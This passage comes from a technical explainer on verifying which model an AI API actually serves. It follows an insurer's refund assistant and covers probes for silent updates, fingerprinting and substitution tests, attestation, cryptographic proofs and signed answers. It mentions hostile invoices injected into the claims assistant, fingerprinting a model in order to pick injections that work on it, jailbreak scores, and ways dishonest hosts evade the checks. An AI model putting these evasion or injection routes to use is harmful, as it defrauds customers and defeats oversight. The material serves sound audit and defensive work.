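If the insurer also has its own account with the provider, it can run the same probe there against a separate reference. An alarm on both routes suggests that the provider changed something. An alarm only on the gateway's route suggests that the gateway did, although the two accounts may also reach different servers at the provider. The engineers should check the provider's changelog and status page at the same time, since a notice there could save them hours.

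They then repeat the probe with more samples, spread over an hour or two. A false alarm should disappear, but so may a real fault that the provider has already fixed. If the result persists, the insurer should restrict refunds before it starts longer tests. It could cut the automatic limit from €200 to €50, so that an employee reviews the €140 suitcase claim, or have employees review every payment if it has enough staff.

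Chishti and colleagues recommend a gate that blocks an update until it passes tests in each risk category. The insurer can't block a silent update this way, because the new configuration is already answering policyholders. The insurer can only put the gate in its own code, in front of the refund tool. Their advice to set a separate threshold for each category is still sound, because a better average score could hide a new weakness to hostile invoices.

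For ordinary claims, the insurer should reuse the questions it asked before the change and compare the results claim by claim. Suppose the assistant got 180 of 200 test claims right before the alarm and 166 afterwards, failing 18 that it used to get right and passing 4 that it used to get wrong. Only those 22 claims matter for the comparison. If accuracy had not really changed, each would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4 would occur about 0.4% of the time. With separate random sets of questions, the figure would be about 4%. Kübler and colleagues also suggest dropping questions that are unlikely to flip, since they add cost but no information about a change.

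If a second model grades the assistant's answers, that grading model may also have changed. Li keeps a fixed set of answers that people have already graded and has the grading model rescore them at regular intervals. Only a change in the grading model can change those scores. In his experiments, this method detected when one Gemini model replaced another in all 60 runs.

To check security, the testers again upload the 300 hostile invoices from March. Suppose none succeeded then and four succeed now. If the true success rate were the same on both dates, all four successes would occur in the later test about 6% of the time, so this is only moderate evidence that the update made the assistant weaker. The insurer should still act on the four successes, because they show a real weakness even if it isn't new. If all 300 fail, skilled testers should still spend some time adapting their attacks.

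| Result of the tests | Decision |
|---|---|
| Claims and security results are about as good as before | Accept the change and restore the normal refund limit |
| The output format has changed, but the decisions are sound | Repair the code that reads the output, test it, then restore the limit |
| The assistant decides more ordinary claims wrongly | Keep employees in charge of the affected claims while engineers adjust the prompt or try another model |
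| Hostile invoices succeed more often | Keep automatic refunds off, report the weakness and switch to a tested backup model |
| Only the gateway's route has changed, and its operator can't explain why | Send refund decisions directly to the provider |

The insurer needs to define "about as good as before" before any alarm, or a manager who wants the assistant back in service will be tempted to choose a generous definition. The insurer might require evidence, at a stated level of confidence, that accuracy on test claims hasn't fallen by more than three percentage points, and also require that no hostile invoice results in a payment. A test that finds no significant difference isn't enough, because a small test often misses a real decline.

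Together AI advises customers who are switching models to compare the replacement with the current model on representative requests, move traffic gradually and keep a fallback. If the insurer stops trusting its current model and has no tested backup, it has to either keep using that model or switch to one it hasn't tested.

Whichever model the insurer keeps, it needs new reference samples and probably new border inputs, because ties in one model seldom carry over to another. It should also review the refunds the assistant issued between the last normal probe and the restriction. If the insurer probes daily and its rule takes two days to reach the threshold, that could be three days of payments, including any to someone who noticed the change before the insurer did.

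## How can a customer tell whether the advertised model answered?

The daily probe compares an endpoint with its own past behavior, so it cannot detect that a gateway has used a cheaper model since the insurer signed up. To detect that, the insurer has to compare the gateway's answers with answers it has good reason to believe came from the advertised model.

For an open-weight model, the tester can download the files, check their hashes and run the model locally. The tester can then generate as many reference answers as their hardware allows and see the probability of every token. Closed models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 run only where their developers allow it, so the tester has to collect reference answers from the official API and trust that the developer serves the model it advertises. If the official API changes between collection and the test, a gateway that serves the advertised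 model will appear to have substituted another.

### Asking the model what it is

The simplest test is to ask the model for its name, but the answer is unreliable even when the gateway is honest. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found that several open models gave the name of a competitor's model, usually because their developers had trained them on its output. For example, openchat_3.5 identified itself as ChatGPT. A dishonest gateway can also put a false name in a hidden system prompt. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) used the system prompt to tell three models that they were Llama, made by Meta, which sharply reduced the share of correct answers.

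LLMmap identifies a model from its answers to eight queries. These include a question about who created the model, harmful requests that most models refuse in their own characteristic wording, and sentences that mix languages. Even a wrong answer can help to identify a model if the model gives it consistently. A small neural network classifies the eight answers. Pasquini and colleagues trained it on answers they generated under many system prompts and temperatures, and it identified 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy.

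The basic form of LLMmap can only choose among the models it was trained on, so it misidentifies any other model. A second form turns the answers into a list of numbers and looks for the closest match in a database. A tester can add new models to the database without retraining the network. LLMmap is designed for the first stage of an attack, and a fraudster could use it to identify the claims assistant's model and then choose injections known to work on that model.

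### Measuring how far apart two sets of answers are

A tester who only wants to know whether two endpoints serve the same model doesn't need to name it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to the endpoint and to the reference. They line up pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token. Let k be that count divided by the maximum length, let y and y′ be two reference answers, and let z and z′ be two answers from the endpoint. The distance between the two sets, a version of a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, is

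D = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

where E is the average over such pairs. Suppose two reference answers agree on average at 12 of 50 positions, two endpoint answers at 13, and one of each at 11. Then D = (12 + 13 − 22)/50 = 0.06. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero. To judge whether 0.06 is unusual, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times, as in the permutation test for log probabilities.

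With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five open models. When the researchers swapped in a different model altogether, the test detected every swap except some between close relatives, such as the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, where its power was 75%.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered four Llama models through nine companies. They accepted an endpoint if its answers matched either the full-precision weights or the common 16-bit version, and 11 of the 31 matched neither. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and the answers from one of them differed from those of the real Llama 3 8B about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Compression, faulty settings or a hidden prompt could also have caused the failures, so a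 failure does not prove that a company substituted another model. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang, one of Gao's co-authors, co-founded that company, but the researchers say that none of the companies knew of the research before publication.

The rank-based uniformity test uses the local model more heavily and needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, generate 100 answers to the same prompt locally and give all 101 a score. To score an answer, they look up where each of its tokens stood in the local model's list of likely next tokens, take the logarithm of each position and average the results. A high score means that the local model finds the wording unlikely. The endpoint's answer then gets the rank

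r = (number of local answers with a lower score + U × number of ties) / 100,

where U is a random number between 0 and 1. If the endpoint serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the local ones. Over 100 prompts, about ten answers should land in the highest tenth. If 30 do, another model or another configuration probably wrote some of them. A standard test, the Cramér–von Mises test, measures how far the ranks depart from an even spread.

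Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over every share of substituted answers, from none to all. The average was 0.39 to 0.64 against 4-bit versions of three small models, and at least 0.86 against hidden prompts that told a model to ignore its safety training. Against 8-bit versions it was at most 0.13, little better than the test's 5% false-alarm rate. A test based on wording can also easily flag an honest host by mistake. A test using Gao and colleagues' distance flagged a Mistral model at Hugging Face every time because the API left out the space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored the space, that test flagged the endpoint only 21% of the time.

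### Substitutions that barely change the text

Cai and colleagues looked for substitutions that would get past such tests. They trained text classifiers to tell four open models from 8-bit versions of the same models. The classifiers were between 49% and 52% accurate, and guessing would score 50%. In earlier research, the same kind of classifier was about 98% accurate at telling different models apart.

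Benchmarks were little help in detecting a substituted model. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. A dishonest host could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. Comparing answers word for word at a temperature of zero is too strict. Over 100 prompts, no commercial endpoint's answers exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies, so this test would flag every endpoint as a substitute.

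A host can cheat effectively by using an altered model for only some of its answers. When an 8-bit version of a large Llama model wrote a fifth of the answers, the power of model equality testing (its chance of detecting the substitution) fell to about 5%, the rate at which it would flag an honest host. For a smaller model, power stayed below 20% even when the 8-bit version wrote all the answers, much less than the median that Gao and colleagues reported across the alterations they tested. Tests that use log probabilities are more sensitive, but the tester needs the advertised model's weights and a host that returns log probabilities.

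### Honest hosts also differ from one another

Hosts choose their own default temperature, penalise repetition to different degrees and sometimes add a system prompt, often without documenting any of it. A test that flags every difference from one reference will flag many honest hosts. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), published in October, accounts for this variation by testing whether *any* legitimate configuration of the advertised model could plausibly have produced the answers.

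A higher temperature makes all of a model's answers somewhat more surprising, while a host that sends one request in ten to another model adds a few answers that the advertised model would have been unlikely to write at any reasonable temperature. The method uses this difference by first correcting for the general shift and then counting the answers that are still unusually surprising.

To score an answer, the tester runs it through a local copy of the advertised model. The surprisal of a token is the negative of its log probability. At temperature T, let sₜ be the surprisal of token t, Hₜ the surprisal that the model would expect on average at that point, and σₜ² its variance. The score of the whole answer is

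z(T) = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²).

Suppose the tokens of an answer have a total surprisal of 32, the expected total under the model is 20, and the variances add up to 9. Then z = (32 − 20)/√9 = 4, so the answer's total surprisal is four standard deviations above the expected value.

Next, the tester finds a single temperature, T̂, for the whole batch by trying every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeping the one at which the sum of the scores is closest to zero. A few substituted answers change T̂ only slightly. In one experiment, it rose from 0.50 to 0.57 when another model wrote 10% of the answers.

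The tester then counts the outliers, which are answers with z(T̂) above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution exactly, 200 honest answers would contain an outlier only about a quarter of the time. Real scores don't, especially when a host penalises repetition, so the researchers set the threshold by experiment. They generated honest answers locally under 16 to 19 configurations, with different temperatures, penalties, system prompts and levels of compression. For each configuration c, they found the 95th percentile of the outlier count K, and they used the largest of these as the threshold:

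τ = max over c of q₀.₉₅(K | c).

The method flags an endpoint if K exceeds the threshold τ. Each configuration in the pool should cause a false alarm at most 5% of the time. A host that uses a configuration outside the pool may be falsely flagged more often.

For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was seven outliers, so the method flags a host only if it finds at least eight. If a host diverts 10% of 200 requests, another model writes about 20 of the answers. At least eight of those 20 must be answers that Qwen3.8-27B would have been very unlikely to write, unless some of its own answers are also outliers. Many answers of 30 tokens or fewer aren't distinctive enough to count, particularly if they come from an earlier version of the same model.

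The table shows results for the main substitute in each experiment, with 200 requests and a 10% substitution rate. The last column gives the highest false-alarm rate among the 26 commercial endpoints that the researchers classed as honest.

| Advertised model | Answers | Main substitute | Power | Highest false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Up to 30 tokens, fixed settings | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.33 | 3.5% |
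| Qwen3.8-27B | Up to 400 tokens, host's default settings | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.69 | 0.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Up to 30 tokens, fixed settings | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Up to 400 tokens, host's default settings | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 1.00 | 6.9% |

These results are strong for such a small share of substituted answers. Doubling the number of requests raised the lowest figure from 0.33 to 0.62. The median power across all 16 combinations of substitute and experiment was 0.99. A test cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. However, the researchers classed endpoints as honest based on their documentation, metadata and a short test of whether they obeyed the temperature setting. If one of the 26 was secretly substituting models, the false-alarm rates would be slightly wrong.

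The method almost completely failed in one case, when the long answers came from Qwen3.6-27B as served on its developer's own platform. The power never exceeded 0.07, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. At that rate, the method easily detected the same model when another company served it. A test that detects a substitute model on one host may therefore fail to detect the same model on another.

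The choice of legitimate configurations also affects which endpoints get flagged. When the researchers removed repetition penalties from the pool of legitimate configurations, the method flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of tests with short answers. They excluded another endpoint from the honest group because its host openly adds a system prompt, and the method flagged it in 79% of tests with short answers and 99% with long ones. Its customers would want to know about the prompt, but they would be wrong to take the flag as evidence of another model.

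### Why older tests had no power in this comparison

Mei and colleagues also tried model equality testing and the rank-based test on the short answers. Neither detected 10% substitution even once in the main comparison, although the papers that introduced them, by Gao and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues, report good power. The results differ mainly because of the threshold. The experiments in those earlier papers used the same temperature and other settings on both sides, so even a small difference was evidence of an altered model. Mei and colleagues required each test to pass honest hosts under every configuration in the pool. Changing the temperature affects all 200 answers, whereas 10% substitution affects about 20, so a threshold high enough to allow for the temperature change will usually miss the substitution.

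The older papers also tested easier cases. Gao and colleagues' 77.4% is for endpoints where an altered model wrote every answer, and Zhu and colleagues' averages include high rates of substitution. The number of answers per prompt mattered less. Mei and colleagues used only two answers per prompt for model equality testing in their main comparison, but the test still had no power in a separate check with ten, even when another model wrote a quarter of the answers. Mei and colleagues adapted both older tests themselves, and people who propose a new method have little reason to optimize the older ones, so the reported zero may understate the test's power.

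*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite failure when model equality testing used a fixed reference while the endpoints' system prompts and temperatures varied. The test caught all 60 substitutions, but it also flagged honest endpoints in 29 of 30 trials. A customer who reads that a test is powerful should therefore check which differences between honest hosts its threshold allows for.

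### Closed models

API-TAIL and the rank-based test both require the model's weights, so the insurer can't use either for a closed model. The insurer can instead compare the gateway's outputs with the official API's, and two methods published in 2026 do this cheaply.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask the model to pick something from a fixed set, such as a letter, a number or a colour. Models have favourites, and these differ from one model to another. The tester collects 1,000 answers to each of five questions from the official API and 50 from the gateway. A chi-squared test on each question then gives a p-value, pⱼ, and the method combines the five as

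T = (1/5) Σⱼ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)].

A p-value of 0.5 adds nothing to the sum, but one of 0.001 adds about 318. If one question gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, T is about 64 and the combined p-value is about 0.005, so one revealing question is enough even if the others show no difference. The method was right more than 99.5% of the time for each of four advertised models, including GPT-6 Sol. Each test of a suspect endpoint cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. But for some models, even a minor configuration change raised a flag, and the researchers stress that a flag doesn't show whether the model or something around it differs.

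Fang and colleagues' method is less sensitive to configuration because it relies on obscure facts. Suppose a model always gives 1887 as the opening year of a minor bridge that opened in 1891. Another model is unlikely to make the same mistake. The method queries the official API for hundreds of such numbers, keeps the questions that always get the same answer, and counts how often the gateway's answers differ from the official ones. It flags the gateway only if they differ clearly more often than the official API's answers differ from each other.

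The method detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper than the advertised model or in the same price class. It raised no false alarms in 30 trials with varied prompts and temperatures, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%. Testing a gateway that offers GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, excluding the one-off cost of preparing the questions.

The method can still miss a gateway that sends only some requests to a different model. In simulations with two rounds of questions, it had a 95% chance of detecting this only when the gateway diverted 15% to 34% of requests to a budget model, or 22% to 55% to one in the same class. An insurer could easily get a clean result even if its gateway diverts one claim in ten.

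For the claims assistant, the choice of tool matters more than the wording. *AgentProv* describes a test that compares which tools models call in a set of prepared situations. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of models the researchers tried. The insurer could build similar situations around its own tools, such as a claim with a missing receipt where the official model nearly always searches the policy before requesting a refund.

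All these methods give more trustworthy evidence when an endpoint fails than when it passes, because a dishonest service can imitate another model's fingerprint.

### Shadow APIs in published research

Many researchers have bought access from services whose models they couldn't identify. Yage Zhang and colleagues examined the code behind papers from two 2024 conferences for *Real Money, Fake Models* and found that 21 of the 92 projects that called a language model API used a shadow API. They then searched for the same web addresses elsewhere and identified 17 such services in 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time Zhang's team finished writing.

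The researchers then tested eight models at each of three services. Of these 24 endpoints, 11 failed an LLMmap fingerprint check. Three more matched the right model, but their answers were unusually far from the official ones.

Some of the 46% of endpoints that failed may still have served the advertised model. On three honest endpoints that the researchers ran themselves, LLMmap raised false alarms 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one failure on average. But LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints in 19 of Fang and colleagues' 30 trials with varied prompts and temperatures, a rate that would produce about 15 failures among 24 honest endpoints. Nobody knows which rate is closer for services that may add their own prompts.

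The GPT-5 results are particularly doubtful. At two services, LLMmap matched the supposed GPT-5 to a GLM-4 model with only nine billion parameters. Yet these endpoints scored just 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics, where a model that small should have done far worse. The researchers suggest that a substitute can score nearly as well as the real model on standard tests, but it seems more likely that LLMmap misidentified the model, perhaps because the one that answered wasn't in its database.

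The evidence is stronger when several checks agree. One service's DeepSeek-Reasoner was 39 percentage points less accurate than the official model on the mathematics test, and it had the fingerprint of DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason before it answers. Customers of that endpoint were probably not getting the reasoning they had paid for.

The sharpest fall in accuracy came from endpoints that passed the fingerprint check. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through all three services. The researchers suspect that the services used the real model but turned off or greatly reduced its reasoning to save money. Identity tests aren't designed to detect reduced reasoning. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) reports that none of the earlier methods it reviews can check how much reasoning a customer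 receives. One of them excludes this check because customers can see the number of reasoning tokens, which assumes that the gateway reports the number accurately.

Security tests run through such a service can also mislead. One jailbreak technique scored 0.90 out of 1 for harmfulness on the official Gemini 2.5 Flash but only about 0.67 on the three services. An insurer that ran its penetration test through one of them would have thought the official model safer than it was.

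Price is an uncertain indicator of whether a service uses the advertised model. Across the 24 endpoints, the researchers found no relation between a service's price and its drop in accuracy, but they could easily have missed one in such a small sample. Fang and colleagues compared cheap and expensive access to Claude Opus 4.6 on the same seven platforms. Their method flagged the cheap version on five platforms and the expensive version on one. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern among low-price gateways.

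### Testing the insurer's gateway

To test its own gateway, the insurer also needs an account with the provider. It should send the same questions through both routes, alternating between them over several days, so that a change at the provider affects both sets of answers. It should request the same settings on both routes and include some of its own test claims along with the short questions. It should also test at busy times, because a gateway that substitutes models only under heavy load might pass when traffic is low.

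If the results differ, the insurer should repeat the test with fresh answers from both routes. If the results differ again and the gateway's operator can't explain why, the insurer can send refund decisions directly to the provider without first proving that a different model answered.

An insurer that already buys a closed model directly from its developer has no independent reference to check the answers against. It could compare the developer's API with the same model on another company's cloud platform, but the answers could differ just because the two services are configured differently. Even if they differed because the services were running different models, the insurer couldn't tell from the answers which service was running the advertised one.

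## Can a provider prove which model ran?

Answers alone can't prove which model produced them, so the provider would have to supply evidence about the computation, using special hardware, a cryptographic proof, or records that let someone else rerun it. Each method is practical for some open-weight models, but the insurer uses a closed one.

### Four things to tie together

Suppose the provider receives the suitcase claim and returns a call to refund €140. A complete proof would link that request and refund call to the weights and the rest of the serving configuration. If the proof left out any of these, a dishonest provider could cheat.

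| Missing from the proof | What the provider could do |
|---|---|
| The request | Supply a valid proof for its answer to a different claim |
| The answer | Run the advertised model, then send a cheaper model's answer |
| The weights | Run the approved software with a smaller or compressed model |
| The rest of the configuration | Run the right weights with a hidden prompt, less reasoning or a shortened conversation |

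The provider could also reuse an old answer to an identical request. The customer can prevent this by adding a nonce, a random number used only once, to the request. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposed proof system for closed models, also includes the rule for choosing tokens in its proof. The system proves that the provider holds a record of the right computation. It does not prove which machine carried out the computation, but that makes no difference to the insurer.

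### Attestation, step by step

A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates, so that even the machine's operator can't read its contents or alter them unnoticed. Attestation is a signed statement, rooted in that hardware, of what software and data it has loaded. Cai and colleagues describe how to build a model endpoint this way. With a freshness check that Xie and colleagues use for gateways, the process would be:

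1. The provider starts a virtual machine inside a trusted execution environment on an Intel or AMD processor and connects it to an Nvidia graphics processor with similar protection.
2. The processor hashes the core of the operating system and its startup settings as they load. The result is called the measurement. One of the measured programs then checks the rest of the disk.
3. The inference program hashes the model's weights and checks that they match the hash assigned to the model name.
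4. The program creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one inside the protected area.
5. The insurer's software sends a nonce. The processor signs a report containing the nonce, the measurement and a hash of the public key, using a signing key that the chip maker vouches for.
6. The insurer's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected one. Only then does it send the claim, over a connection that ends inside the protected area.

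The last step ties the answer to the model, because only the attested program can reply over that connection. An ordinary gateway would break this link, since the insurer's connection would end there. The attested program would then have to sign each answer with its private key.

The measurement is useful only if someone outside the provider inspects the inference program and confirms that building it produces the same measurement. Cai and colleagues therefore require the program to be open source, though the weights can stay secret. Anyone can compute the expected hash of an open-weight model, but for a closed model, the insurer has to trust the provider that a given hash belongs to Claude Opus 5. The insurer can still check that the hash in September matches the one from March. A system prompt or filter needs its own hash, and this method can't prove what runs outside the protected area.

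### Speed, and what customers can buy

Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown by running Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100, with and without the protection.

| Measure | Requests at once | Unprotected | Protected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% |

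The last row matters most to a provider because it serves many customers at once and charges by the token. A 3% loss gives it little reason to refuse. But the experiment used a small model on one graphics processor, and the largest models run on many processors that constantly exchange data.

Companies already sell attested services. Xie and colleagues cite Phala, which offers a private API to models in trusted execution environments, and RedPill, a confidential gateway. They also describe services that let customers verify the whole serving system before sending a prompt. To use one, the insurer would have to switch to a model the service hosts. A provider may also lack suitable hardware, since Song says the method doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

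### Trusting the chip maker

With attestation, the insurer relies less on the provider's honesty and more on the chip maker's design, firmware and signing keys. Anyone who obtains a processor's signing key can sign a report for software that the processor never ran. In 2018, researchers extracted such keys from SGX, Intel's earlier form of protected area, using an attack called Foreshadow.

The provider is also well placed to attack the hardware, because it has physical access to the machines. Xie and colleagues exclude physical attacks, and attacks that exploit a processor's internal behaviour, from their design's guarantees. Still, for a large company, breaking into its own processors to forge reports would be a much more deliberate fraud than quietly serving a compressed model. Attestation should therefore deter the more likely kinds of cheating, even if it can't stop a determined provider.

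### Proving the arithmetic

A cryptographic proof doesn't depend on trusted hardware. It works because checking a calculation can be far cheaper than doing it. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the provider claims that AB = C, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Computing AB in the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column of numbers, r, and test whether

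A(Br) = Cr,

which takes about 50 million. If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime p and C is wrong anywhere, the test misses the error with probability at most 1/p, or less than one in two billion for the prime used in Solberg (2026), in *Sable*.

The insurer doesn't have the weights, so the provider first publishes a commitment, a short string that ties the provider to one set of weights. The proof then reduces a claim about the model's output to a claim about the layer before it, and so on back to the input, until the insurer has only a few values to check against the commitment. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing anything else about the weights.

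The best-known early system, zkLLM (2024), took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, after 986 seconds preparing commitments. A single pass can cover a whole finished text, so *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) overestimates the time for one answer at 18 days by multiplying the 803 seconds by 2,000 tokens. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that zkLLM took about 25.5 minutes for 32 layers on inputs of 2,048 tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds to produce a proof for a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.36 seconds to check it.

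Newer systems are much faster. Solberg's Sable proved a run of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics card, for 6.4 cents. A refund takes two requests, so if each were that long, the proofs would add about 13 cents to the cost of a €140 payment. The insurer could hold the money until it had checked them. However, each proof is 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check. The proofs also aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable suits only open-weight models.

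Anthropic has developed a system called FlashProve that hides the weights. According to Solberg, it works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, and produces proofs of about 19 megabytes. By default, each proof checks only whether one token was the model's most likely next token. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling or detect when the provider cuts a reply short. The startup Attestable launched commercial zero-knowledge proofs in August 2026. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, they were limited to 16,000 tokens and the published speeds were alpha results.

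### The model in the proof and the model in service

These proofs work on whole numbers, while providers normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, where rounding varies with the hardware and the load. A provider that wants exact proofs must therefore serve a whole-number version of its model. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5 had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The same kind of conversion had little effect on the performance of two Qwen3 models, which scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard benchmarks. The insurer would have to run its security tests on the converted model.

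Song's design leaves the provider's normal software in place. It records the computation and then proves that randomly chosen pieces are correct to within ordinary rounding error. If at least half the pieces are wrong, k random checks miss all of them with probability at most (1/2)ᵏ. With 105 checks, even a provider that could retry 2⁶⁴ times would pass every check with probability below 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion.

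At the default threshold of half, a provider that skips slightly less than half the computation, or replaces slightly less than half the tokens, can still pass every time. Lowering the threshold to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Song argues that realistic ways of saving money, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, affect nearly all the pieces. That is reasonable for cost-cutting, but a provider or an intruder who wanted to steal a refund would need to change only the few tokens that make up the bank account number. Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee. The system is also at an early stage, and a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

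### Rerunning the computation

A verifier who has the weights can check an answer with less computation by rerunning the model, but a rerun on another machine gives slightly different numbers even when the provider ran the model it claimed.

TOPLOC checks which model ran by comparing the model's largest internal values, which rounding disturbs least. Every 32 tokens, the provider's software saves the 128 largest values from the last layer in a 258-byte record. The verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model in one pass, which is faster than generating it token by token, and checks that the values nearly match. In Ong and colleagues' tests, the method caught every change of model and every altered system prompt, and accepted every answer produced as claimed, even when graphics processors and software differed. It was less reliable at telling 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic.

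A dishonest provider can get around TOPLOC by generating the answer with a small model and then running it through the advertised model. The saved values will be correct, although the advertised model didn't choose any of the words. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) points out that any method based only on internal values has this weakness. Its alternative, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of tokens.

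Many servers choose a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. If ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, gᵢ the random number and T the temperature, the total is

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ.

A provider and a verifier who share a random seed generate the same random number gᵢ for each candidate token. Suppose the temperature T is 1, "approve" scores 2.0 and "refuse" scores 1.5, and their random numbers are 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the model should write "refuse". If the provider's answer says "approve", the verifier records a gap of 0.3. Rounding can change which token has the higher total when the totals are close, so the method averages the gaps over many tokens. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method needed only 300 tokens to detect 4-bit compression almost perfectly, but thousands to detect subtler changes.

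Because Token-DiFR averages over a batch of answers, it could also miss one altered word in a refund call. At a temperature of zero there is no randomness to share, so customers of open-weight models can use the method without the provider's help. But a dishonest host could evade this check by serving the real model only for requests at that temperature.

| Method | What the verifier needs | Cost | Rounding differences | Remaining way to cheat |
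|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Signed report and expected hashes | 3% of throughput under load | Don't affect the check | Attack the hardware |
| zkLLM | Commitment and proof | 803 s for a 13-billion-parameter model | Avoided by using whole numbers | Choose tokens by another rule |
| Sable | Commitment and proof | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | Avoided by using whole numbers | None known for the text it covers |
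| FlashProve | Commitment and proof | About 9 s per 1,024-token window, in batches | Avoided by using whole numbers | Cut the reply short |
| FlashProve-Next | Commitment and proof | 450 s for a 0.6-billion-parameter model | Allowed within set limits | Change a few tokens |
| TOPLOC | Weights, full input and saved values | 0.26 ms per token, plus a rerun | Tolerates them well | Let a small model write the text |
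| Token-DiFR | Weights, full input and seed | A rerun | Tolerates them over many tokens | Alter an occasional token |

The insurer can't use either of the last two on a closed model, because it has neither the weights nor the provider's hidden prompts. But a provider could run them on its own servers to find faults early. Karvonen and colleagues give Anthropic's 2025 sampling bug, which went unnoticed for weeks, as an example of the problem.

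### Signed answers

A gateway that rewrites refund calls is a simpler problem, because the provider only has to sign what it sends. *Rewriting the Response Path* proposes a scheme called sign-c that signs the parts of an answer that software acts on. The provider's signature covers

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩,

where s is the session, t the turn in the conversation, q the request, c the tool calls and H a hash. The function κ puts the contents into a standard form, so that a gateway can change spacing or the order of fields without invalidating the signature. If it changes the bank account number, the hash changes too and a small program at the insurer rejects the call before any money moves.

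The insurer has to get the provider's public key by a route the gateway doesn't control. Its software can then treat a missing signature as an attack, so the gateway can't avoid detection by removing the signature. In tests, sign-c rejected every altered tool call and none of 694 honest responses. It added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to model calls that typically took 17.8 seconds. It doesn't sign ordinary text, so a gateway could still put a false telephone number in the message to the policyholder. *AEX* signs the complete response, but a gateway that legitimately rewrites anything must add its own signed receipt.

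Neither scheme proves which model ran. *AEX* states that its signature doesn't establish which weights were used or rule out hidden prompts, and that a dishonest signer can sign a false account. A provider that substitutes a cheaper model can still sign that model's answers.

Large providers don't appear to offer even this much. *Rewriting the Response Path* reported in May 2026 that providers attached no integrity tags that customers could verify, and in November Solberg still described customers of hosted models as receiving only text. Cost can't be the main obstacle, since a provider would need only a key pair and one signature per response.

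### Sealed gateways

The gateway's operator can offer similar protection without waiting for the provider. Xie and colleagues built a gateway called AEGIS in which only the code that handles messages runs in a trusted execution environment. Billing, login and the choice of account stay outside, where the operator can manage them but can't read the messages. The insurer's software verifies the measurement before it sends anything. The protected code passes each message unchanged to a destination on a fixed list.

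That code is 851 lines long, short enough for a customer to realistically have it reviewed. When the researchers planted ten faults in a test version, one AI coding agent found eight of them and another found all ten. For small requests, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds, 2.0 of which came from the hardware protection. A 4-megabyte request, such as one with a photographed invoice, took an extra 183 milliseconds. The operator can still see the size and timing of encrypted messages, which may be enough to reconstruct some of the text.

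AEGIS would stop the gateway's operator from redirecting the suitcase refund, but it assumes that the provider is honest. It guarantees that the insurer receives what the provider sent, whichever model produced it. An insurer worried about both the operator and the provider would need attestation by the provider, plus either a sealed gateway or signed answers.

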